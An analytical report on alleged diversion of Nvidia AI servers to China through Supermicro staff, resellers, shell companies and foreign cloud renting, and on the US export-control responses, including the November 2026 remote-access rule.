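OBON's connection to Thailand's national AI programme very likely helped make its orders look plausible. An unknown Bangkok company asking for more than a billion dollars of servers a year would normally worry a compliance officer. But a company that had helped set up the national AI cloud could readily explain such orders, especially when dozens of governments were paying for similar projects and server makers were competing for the work.

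The orders were large for a national AI project, though not absurdly so. Nvidia's sales for such projects in fiscal 2026 averaged roughly $750 million a country across the 40 or more countries that reportedly have one, including the Gulf states and others much richer than Thailand. Company-1 was spending about $1.25 billion a year with a single server maker. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia's figure covers different dates and excludes what server makers charge for their own work, but it suggests that someone should have asked why Thailand needed so many servers.

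There is no public evidence that anybody at Supermicro approved a sale because of Siam AI. The argument assumes that OBON probably benefited from its reputation, but the defendants are accused of using more direct methods, such as false records. If Liaw and Chang were vouching for OBON, a compliance officer may not have needed another reason to trust it.

A real national programme should be easier to check than a private start-up because there is evidence of it outside the company placing the order. A ministry has a budget for it, and officials can say which firm is building the data centre and when it will open. A seller could have asked the Thai government directly whether OBON was buying for it. The answer would also have distinguished a company with a government contract from one that had only helped to found something described as "national". Asking these questions would have taken little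 effort relative to the size of a $2.5 billion account, though a salesman might reasonably fear annoying a customer with government connections.

### The missing hundred megawatts

Officials said that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of power that its orders needed. Such a shortfall is a useful warning sign even when a buyer has invented an end user, because thousands of AI servers cannot run without a large supply of electricity.

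The officials' figure is close to the power that $2.5 billion of servers would need, whether they are all H100 servers or include many B200s. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. At $220,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,400 of them, which would need about 114 megawatts before cooling. B200 servers draw more power but cost much more, so an order with many of them would need somewhat less power per dollar.

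Supermicro had the server information needed for this sum, because it knew the quantity and configuration of every server it sold and designs their power supplies. It may not have known how much electricity OBON had, in which case it would have had to ask. The allegedly false leases seem intended to answer that question, since they suggested that Company-1 had data-centre capacity for its purchases. Because a buyer can produce documents for a site it does not have, the compliance team would have had to check whether a lease was genuine by contacting the landlord or the electricity company, or by sending someone whom neither Chang nor the customer had chosen.

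Nvidia's defence of sales to growing start-ups has some merit. A new cloud company has to order chips long before it can use them, often before its building is finished, and may rent space at several sites. If sellers refused every customer whose order exceeded its current power supply, only established cloud companies could expand. Aolani, for example, ordered far more hardware than it was running at the time, and Nvidia had no objection.

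But this defence weakens with each delivery. It can explain why a start-up has no power for its servers when it places its first order, but not why it still has none a year later, when it places its tenth and the first nine are supposedly in a warehouse. A server maker could let a new customer grow and still require most of the last shipment to be running before it sends the next. Nothing in the prosecutors' statement suggests that Supermicro applied such a condition to Company-1.

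Nvidia's responsibility is harder to judge because Supermicro was the seller. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reported in December 2026 that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the alleged diversion of Supermicro products. The newspaper's sources said prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target. Nvidia says it cooperates with all government requests. Its co-founder Jensen Huang told lawmakers that month, in prepared remarks, that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. His statement leaves open whether Nvidia had reason to suspect a company further down the chain and did not investigate.

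### How much Supermicro should have noticed

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. This fits the prosecutors' figure of $2.5 billion, which would be a twentieth of $50 billion. One would expect senior managers to know the name of a customer that size and to have some idea of what it was doing with the servers.

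Supermicro's history also gave it reason to be careful. In 2006, when it was a much smaller company, it pleaded guilty to a criminal export-control charge over exports to Iran.

Supermicro's later problems were mostly about accounting. Nasdaq temporarily delisted the company in 2018 for not filing its financial reports, as Jacobs recounts. In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, criticised Supermicro in a report for, among other things, rehiring Liaw, who had rejoined the board in 2023. The Justice Department sent subpoenas after that report, and the auditor Ernst & Young resigned later that year. Ernst & Young wrote in its letter that it could no longer rely on what Supermicro's management or audit committee told it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Indictment of Super Micro Co-Founder Has a Long Backstory* (2026).

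None of this shows that anyone besides the accused knew about diversion to China. An auditor's doubts about management are still relevant, because export-compliance staff face the same problem as auditors when they depend on senior colleagues for information. Liaw was unusually senior. He ran business development and sat on the board, and Fortune (2026) describes him as a close confidant of Charles Liang, the chief executive. A junior employee who held up an order from one of Liaw's customers would have been challenging a founder of the company.

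Supermicro says Liaw, Chang and Sun deceived it. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and said it had a "robust compliance program". It put Liaw and Chang, both employees, on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. It later cut ties with Liaw and Chang too, Liaw resigned from the board, and Liang appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

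The independent directors also opened a review of the alleged scheme and the company's wider export compliance system. Scott Angel led the review with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. In August 2026 Supermicro said that its current senior management had not known about the scheme. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also dismissed several employees after the review.

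This result helps the company but is rather narrow. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was part of senior management until March. A finding that executives did not know also does not establish whether they should have asked more about a customer that brought in a twentieth of their revenue. Supermicro commissioned the review itself, although the outside lawyers and the director, a former audit partner, have their own reputations to protect.

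Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, had subpoenaed Supermicro for documents about its customers, including Company-1. Shareholders have also sued. In one suit, they accuse directors and officers of enabling the alleged scheme and misleading investors, according to *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026).

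According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to an investigation there, a claim the company disputes. Manhattan prosecutors are also looking at whether entities linked to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, helped smuggle Supermicro products. It is unclear whether that inquiry concerns the same shipments, and Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

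### Where the prosecution stands

Liaw's trial was planned for 2 November 2026. In June his lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, and that its response could produce documents material to the defence. The court moved the trial to March 2027, according to *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). Some articles published in October still gave the old date.

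| Defendant | Role, according to prosecutors | Plea | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice president | Not guilty, 1 April 2026 | Trial due in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | General manager in the Taiwan office | None | At large |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and "fixer" | Guilty, 8 October 2026 | Sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |

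The March indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate export-control law, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States, and conspiring to defraud the government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. Liaw is free on a $5 million bond, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*.

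Sun also pleaded not guilty at first. He later changed his plea under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three he faced in the original indictment.

Sun's guilty plea is the firmest evidence so far that the diversion happened. He was allegedly in the warehouse with the dummy servers, and he has accepted criminal responsibility for helping to send real ones to China. The terms of his deal are not public, so it is unclear whether he admitted to the $510 million or any other sum. His plea is weaker evidence against anyone else, and American courts generally do not let a jury treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof that another is guilty.

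Sun could still testify against Liaw. Neither side has said whether Sun has agreed to cooperate, but his sentencing comes six months after the trial date, and prosecutors often delay sentencing for cooperating witnesses until after they testify.

To convict Liaw, prosecutors will have to prove that he acted wilfully. It will not be enough to show that servers he helped to sell ended up in China, or that he pressed colleagues to release a shipment, since sales executives also do that for honest customers. The encrypted messages will probably matter most, particularly any in which he discussed delivery to China. Supermicro's records of the holds and audits could help either side, depending on what the compliance team told him and how he got the shipments moving again.

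## Resellers and shell companies: cases in California, Taiwan, Singapore and India

Prosecutors accuse Liaw and Chang of knowing that their customer was a front for buyers in China. In most other smuggling cases, nobody has accused the server maker's staff of similar knowledge. The maker typically sold to a reseller, which named a plausible end user in a country to which servers could be exported without a licence, and the servers went somewhere else. The maker does not normally see the reseller's contract with its customer, where the reseller got the money, or what a freight company does with the crates after they land.

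### Greg Lui's orders for Malaysia

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024 and included A100 and H100 chips. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui and his associates allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where this hardware did not need a licence. He has pleaded not guilty.

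Prosecutors say Lui emailed an associate in January 2024 that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, and attached a form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send them on to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). They say he ordered 27 of the servers from a US manufacturer later that month for about $7.6 million and arranged shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list barred sending the chips to China without a licence, according to RedState's *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026). Two months later, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to a buyer in China.

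A manufacturer that checked only the paperwork would have found little wrong with this order. A compliance form records only the buyer's promises, and a smuggler can sign one as easily as an honest customer. STL.News describes the Malaysian buyer as a transshipment company, which would be an odd end user for AI servers because its business is moving other people's goods. But the manufacturer may never have seen it listed as the end user, since Lui allegedly supplied documents naming permissible ones.

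The payments were more revealing, because two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, well over half of the alleged total. Shipping companies normally charge to move servers and have no reason to buy hundreds of them. Earthmade's bank could have noticed these payments, but the manufacturer would have seen only the payment it received from Earthmade.

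It is unclear who first noticed the scheme. If the email about the 27 servers is genuine, a Malaysian official heard about them two and a half years before Lui's arrest. The published accounts do not explain why the associate sent the email or what the official did next.

The most serious allegation is that Lui sold to the Chinese government. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, made it in the Justice Department's announcement, but he did not name a ministry, military unit or laboratory. Other officials warned that such chips could strengthen China's armed forces. That risk is a reason for the controls, but it is little evidence of who received these servers. The public evidence so far does not identify a military user.

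### The link to 2CRSi

Lui's company also bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million from a manufacturer that the indictment does not name. CBS News found records linking Lui to 2CRSi, a French server maker whose American branch is an elite Nvidia partner. 2CRSi's website listed another of Lui's firms, Topmost Corp., as an "authorized partner", and his company's website listed him as an authorised reseller of 2CRSi.

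2CRSi is therefore a possible source of the 100 servers, but there are others. Kovar (2026) found in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model. Lui also listed Supermicro as a customer, though one would expect it to be a supplier.

2CRSi told shareholders in November that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had sent it a grand jury subpoena about "a customer that we ourselves had reported to the authorities". The description fits Lui, whom the same office is prosecuting, but CBS News does not quote the company naming him. 2CRSi says no authority has made any allegation against it or its employees.

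If Lui was that customer, then a server maker noticed something suspicious and told the government, as officials hope server makers will. Reporting it before delivery might have kept the servers out of China, but after the last shipment a report could only have helped investigators. CBS News doesn't say when the report was made or what prompted it.

2CRSi (2026) has since explained in a letter to shareholders why a seller may be unable to prove where its servers went. In June 2026 Grizzly Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, accused 2CRSi of inventing nearly all its revenue through undisclosed related companies. An independent expert found that accusation unfounded, but 2CRSi's auditor then declined to certify its accounts, for reasons the company set out in the letter.

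In a standard sale, 2CRSi receives the servers at its premises, inspects them and often configures them before shipping. During the AI boom the company also made "back-to-back" sales, in which its supplier delivered straight to the customer. Sometimes the customer also paid the supplier directly. The supplier or the customer then kept the documents showing shipment, receipt and final destination. When the auditor wrote to customers to confirm the deals, some did not reply or gave unsatisfactory answers. The auditor concluded that it did not have enough evidence to judge what these transactions were or whether they complied with regulations.

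2CRSi makes servers, but in these deals it acted as a reseller. An official who asked it where the machines were would then have had to ask its supplier or its customer.

The expert found that a very small German company had ordered 194 servers with a list price of €110 million, and that somebody else had paid for them in full before delivery (2CRSi, 2026). Payment in advance protects the seller against default, but it does not show who wanted the servers. The expert confirmed that 2CRSi had been paid for €425 million of transactions, but had "major reservations" about some of the documents and about the final destination or ownership of the equipment.

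Neither the auditor's refusal nor the expert's reservations show that any servers went to China. The auditor's concerns cover the two financial years from July 2024, mostly after Lui's alleged shipments. They are still good evidence of how much a seller can fail to record when business is growing by 75% a year.

A server maker's delivery and billing records can place the same sale in different regions. 2CRSi reported that about 71% of its revenue in 2023–24 came from deliveries in Asia, while it billed about half from North America, according to Zonebourse's *2CRSi répond aux 34 allégations de Grizzly Research*. The company says both figures are right because it can bill a sale in one region and deliver it in another. It says its American business grew partly because the US controls of October 2022 freed up Nvidia components originally meant for China.

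2CRSi has hired a fourth full-time lawyer to work on compliance and a US law firm for export controls, and has promised to document every transaction from end to end. By late November it had more than $460 million of signed orders awaiting export compliance, according to BFM Bourse's *2CRSi signe 460 MUSD de commandes, en attente de conformité export*.

### A Hong Kong company on the email thread

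A server maker did stop one of these sales in early 2024. US prosecutors have accused Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who ran technology companies in New York and Georgia, and Stanley Yi Zheng, who ran one in Hong Kong, of conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The Justice Department says that English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company in October 2023, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip.

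CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a $61.8 million order for 232 servers, which may be a smaller version of the same deal. Prosecutors did not name the Californian server maker, but CRN infers from the model number that it was probably Supermicro. Prosecutors have not charged the company in this case.

On 26 January 2024 the server maker wrote to English that it was worried the servers would end up in China. The email thread included Zheng's company, which was based in China, but not the Thai company that was supposedly buying the servers. Employees of the chip maker, probably Nvidia, were suspicious too. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded English's partial payment.

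Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well". It did work, but the suspects made the scheme easier to detect by copying a Hong Kong businessman on correspondence about an order from Thailand. According to prosecutors, Zheng understood the danger and wrote in a group chat, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". A more careful group would have left the businessman off the thread and included someone from the Thai company.

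In April 2024, after the refund, English asked the same maker to export 500 H100s to a different Thai company, this time with a certificate naming that company as the end user. Nvidia says the group never received any GPUs from it, so a seller that keeps track of customers it has refused may be better at blocking such orders than one that considers each order separately. But a refused customer could go to another seller that doesn't know about the refusal.

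BIS also received a warning in early 2024, when an anonymous tip about English's company included screenshots of the emails. Border officers detained Kelly's phone and laptop two years later, in February 2026, and the arrests followed in March. English's messages may help his defence, because he wrote that he wanted written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. He also worried about losing his partnership with the server maker, which suggests that the threat of being cut off has some effect on resellers.

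If CRN is right about Supermicro, the company stopped this order a few months after its co-founder allegedly began the $2.5 billion scheme. Its compliance process may have been reasonably good at catching suspicious outsiders but weak when a senior colleague vouched for the buyer.

### Hao Global, a shell company with plenty of money

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty to smuggling, so the case against them is much better established than the one against Lui. Hsu bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina between October 2024 and May 2025 and tried to send them to China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*.

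Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. It received more than $50 million in wire transfers from people and companies with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company. A supplier that looked into Hao Global's business should have wondered how it could afford so many chips. But credit checks are meant to catch customers who might not pay, so they can miss a well-funded shell company.

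Hsu also lied on the shipping documents, describing the goods with terms such as "adapter modules". Customs officers would see these descriptions when the goods left the country, but the supplier might not, because its sale was already complete.

The $160 million in the charges overstates what reached China. Prosecutors said they had seized millions of dollars' worth of GPUs and stopped about $100 million more from going overseas. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the Nvidia goods and cash seized in the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, at over $50 million. It also announces the arrest of two other businessmen, whose cases are separate from Hsu's plea.

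Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said such chips could help design weapons or operate drones. Prosecutors did not say that anyone had used Hsu's chips for these purposes, and they declined to speculate about whether a foreign government was involved. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

### Taiwan's prosecutions

Taiwanese prosecutors have also started bringing cases. In September 2026 they indicted nine people over the illegal export of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The B300, a Blackwell chip, is much more advanced than the A100s and H100s in Lui's case.

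Albatron, a Taiwanese hardware company, has also come up in a smuggling investigation. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, reported in July that prosecutors in Keelung had detained someone in the case. It is unclear whether the nine people indicted in September were part of that investigation, so the B300 exports should not be attributed to Albatron. Public reports in English also omit the details most important for judging what a server maker could have seen, including the declared end users and the names of the Chinese buyers.

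Taiwan is an important place to prosecute because so many server shipments start there. An exporter in Taiwan can send servers directly to China without involving an American reseller or a Malaysian freight company. US law may still apply through the foreign direct product rule, but American prosecutors would need to get hold of the defendants and the evidence, while Taiwanese prosecutors can search the exporter's office.

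### Singapore's fraud case and the servers in Russia

In February 2025 Singapore police charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with fraud by false representation for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. The authorities had begun investigating after an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain restricted Nvidia chips, and that investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

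Dell and Supermicro would have known the names of the Singaporean buyers and the assurances they gave. The servers went on to Malaysia after delivery, when the makers had no automatic way to track them. Shanmugam did not identify a state or military user.

Bloomberg reported in October 2024, based on trade records, that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year. They were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 each, which is close to the price Lui allegedly paid for each of his 27. Bloomberg identified the Russian buyers as trading companies, which could have resold the servers to almost anyone, so the records did not establish that the Russian state or military used them.

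A pharmaceutical company might want a few AI servers for drug research, but it would be unlikely to want more than a thousand. If Dell had sold to it directly, the size of the order would have been an obvious warning. A distributor could have made the quantity much harder to see by selling the servers in several batches.

### Export crime or fraud

| Case | Legal basis | Known position | State or military user named |
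|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Lui | US export-control, smuggling and money-laundering charges | Not guilty plea | Chinese government, according to the FBI; no agency named |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | US charges of conspiring to smuggle and violate export controls | Charged March 2026 | None |
| Hsu and Hao Global | US smuggling and unlawful-export charges | Guilty pleas | None |
| B300 exports from Taiwan | Taiwanese prosecution for illegal export | Nine people indicted September 2026 | None reported |
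| Servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia | Singaporean fraud charges | Three people charged February 2025 | None |
| Dell servers sent from India to Russia | None; press investigation | Reported October 2024 | None |

In the United States it is a crime to wilfully export goods without a required licence, or to conspire to do so. Lui faces up to 50 years in prison, with a maximum of 20 on each of his two conspiracy counts and 10 for smuggling. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* gives the correct total, but Tom's Hardware puts it too low, at 20. Prosecutors can bring a conspiracy charge even when the seller has cancelled the order, as in the case against English.

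Singapore's fraud charges concern what the buyers told the suppliers. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a company there to get its goods is a crime under Singapore's own law. Prosecutors therefore need to prove that the buyers made false statements, but not that the servers reached China, which would be hard if the servers could be traced only as far as a Malaysian warehouse. This makes the server maker's records of what the buyer declared very important, since an end-user form can help convict the person who signed it even if it didn't prevent the sale.

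A fraud case is strongest when the server maker was deceived. If someone inside the company knew the real destination, defence lawyers could argue that the buyer had not deceived the company. An American export case avoids that problem, because the company's knowledge does not excuse the smuggler and may make its staff defendants too.

Taiwan's approach is closer to the American one. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods to China and makes it a crime to do so without one. Prosecutors can therefore bring charges under Taiwanese law without proving a breach of US law. India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so American law may be an Indian exporter's main legal risk. Washington can put such a company on the Entity List but would need India's help to search its offices or arrest its staff.

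## Megaspeed: when Chinese companies rent servers outside China

Smugglers have to move servers out of the country where the buyer said they would stay. A Chinese company can avoid moving them by renting servers in that country, as INF Tech did in Jakarta, and using them over the internet. The server maker's paperwork is then accurate, the serial numbers match, and an inspector would find every machine in its rack.

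The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in under three years. US officials suspect that it diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The New York Times reported that it provided computing power to Chinese companies, which US rules did little to prevent for most of Megaspeed's existence. In one week in November 2026, BIS restricted this kind of renting and put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

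### How renting escaped the controls

A customer that rents a server gets an account, uploads its data and software, runs a job and downloads the result, which may be a finished AI model. The chips stay where they are, but the customer gets most of the benefit of owning them.

US controls mainly covered the hardware. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence for roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore were not among them, so a cloud company in either country with no Chinese parent could generally buy servers without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

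BIS had advised cloud companies that computing services fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited.

The Biden administration tried to deal with the problem by controlling access to the chips. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a Malaysian operator would often have needed US approval to get its chips, with exceptions for buyers and data centres that officials considered safe. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

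After the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, BIS took 18 months to issue a general replacement. Because of this gap, a Malaysian cloud company that bought Blackwell chips without needing a licence did not have to screen its remote users, even though the January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register (2026) required this of Chinese buyers of licensed H200s, which are less powerful.

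### From online games to $4.6 billion of imports

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese games company. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, making it the largest buyer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. C4ADS gives the same total but credits it to Bloomberg and The New York Times, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

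At the prices in the other cases, $4.6 billion would buy about 66,000 to 167,000 chips. The lower number is for Blackwell racks at $5 million each, and the higher one is for eight-chip H100 servers at $220,000 each. Both estimates are crude, because the imports may include networking equipment and other parts.

Much of the business was in Malaysia. Megaspeed's subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. That year it borrowed money from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and pledged its entire business as collateral, the Financial Times reported. The newspaper also found that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

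The loan helps explain how a young company could finance so much hardware. It also gave Alibaba a claim on the servers if Speedmatrix failed to repay. But the loan alone does not show that Alibaba owned or controlled Speedmatrix, or decided who used its chips.

Megaspeed's ownership matters more under US law, because exporters would have needed a licence to send it advanced chips if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the chips never left Malaysia. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* identifies Megaspeed's owner as Swiftdata, another Singapore company. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but that is far too weak to establish that the ultimate parent had its headquarters there.

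Public reporting has identified only one server maker, Aivres, as a supplier to Megaspeed, and the published totals do not show how much of the $4.6 billion came from Aivres. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer. Other server makers may have been involved, since the Commerce Department asked Nvidia about both its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

Aivres could have found out that Megaspeed, a company spun off from a games business, was buying an unusually large number of servers. But it would not necessarily have known who rented them. In Jakarta it did know, because it had found the tenant itself.

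### Diversion and renting

Two allegations about Megaspeed are often confused. One is that it shipped restricted chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The other is that it rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, which was often legal.

There is little public evidence of physical diversion. The Commerce Department's monitoring detected suspicious activity that may have involved diversion, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's authorities have also tried to trace shipments of servers. But neither US department leading the investigation had announced charges against Megaspeed by the time BIS listed it, and BIS did not claim that diversion had occurred.

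There is better evidence that Chinese companies rented servers. CBS News, citing The New York Times, names Alibaba and ByteDance as the customers of Megaspeed and Aolani. Senator Maria Cantwell complained more broadly in a letter to the commerce secretary, citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). She said the department had not closed that route despite warnings.

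BIS now argues that some of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Many companies evidently thought this covered only shipments to such an entity. In November 2026, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to those shipments, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Under BIS's interpretation, an exporter also needed a licence if a Chinese company was the purchaser, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

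This could substantially change the legal position of past sales. If a data centre rented 60% of its capacity to Alibaba, the company that shipped its servers may have needed a licence, whereas at 40% it may not have. Lawyers thought that Aivres's sale of 32 racks for a site in Jakarta was lawful, but BIS could now disagree if INF Tech was using more than half of the computing there. Investigators might also ask whether Alibaba had indirectly bought the servers that its subsidiary helped to finance through the loan to Speedmatrix.

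BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had broken the requirement. Holland & Knight puts the word "clarification" in quotation marks, which suggests that its lawyers think the reading is new. The reading does not strictly contradict BIS's earlier guidance, since one concerns the shipment of a server and the other the rental service. But a company that had relied on the guidance could reasonably argue that any violation was not wilful.

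Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has ordered an internal inquiry, according to 444's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions. That denial covers physical diversion, but not what Alibaba rented from Megaspeed or why Apex lent Speedmatrix money.

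There is also little public evidence of a military user. Alibaba denies helping the military and has sued over its place on the Pentagon's list. CBS News reports that the company won a preliminary injunction in October. Even if the Pentagon is right about Alibaba, that would not show that Alibaba used Megaspeed's servers for military work.

### The investigation and the "no sell" list

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singapore police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Huang left the company in August.

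The two departments did not publish this timeline until 17 November 2026. They have not explained what prompted Nvidia's decision, but the request for records a month earlier would have made the government's interest in Megaspeed obvious.

Nvidia's decision may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. Chris McGuire said that the company kept buying them afterwards, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). McGuire worked on export controls at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. The Commerce Department had not answered either point.

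If McGuire is right, Nvidia's staff may have blocked the parent's name but not the subsidiaries' names. Or a server maker or reseller may have sold Megaspeed Nvidia boards it already had in stock without asking Nvidia. Nvidia says it clears every cloud company that receives its products, including through server makers, so it should be able to say whether any of this happened. A private ban works only if Nvidia tells server makers about it and they also apply it to the buyer's affiliates.

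Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have bound all of those sellers, but BIS did not do so for another 17 months. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said publicly on 13 November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company for months and that "Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the June 2025 visit, so a need for secrecy cannot explain the delay.

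A more likely explanation is Washington's truce with Beijing. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and the administration had reportedly held back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions. BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks after reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to the company.

Singaporean authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, and two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington, according to RedState. If that is accurate, investigators in Singapore, where Megaspeed was based, may have lacked shipping and sales records that American companies could have supplied.

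### The remote access rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on renting servers a week before it listed Megaspeed. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and applies to data centres worldwide. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

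The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so 12 million equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same number, citing TechCrunch.

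That is about 94 ordinary eight-chip servers, worth perhaps $21 million. It is less than half the limit for small orders that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence, according to WilmerHale. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta are far above the threshold, as is the cluster of 36,000 that Aolani planned for ByteDance.

BIS added up the computing power at "linked data centers", separate sites that share work as a single system, to stop companies from dividing a large cluster between buildings. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would be hard to train one huge model on them, but the customer could run many smaller jobs. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold and might not know about the others.

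The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean company rents the servers and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the supplier may still need a licence. Exporters, including server makers, have to find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese owners control any of them. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight both say that if the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

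BIS also covered hardware that operators already have. If an operator starts using its chips to provide restricted access, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which requires authorisation. "Covered chips already installed" abroad may therefore come under a new requirement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some.

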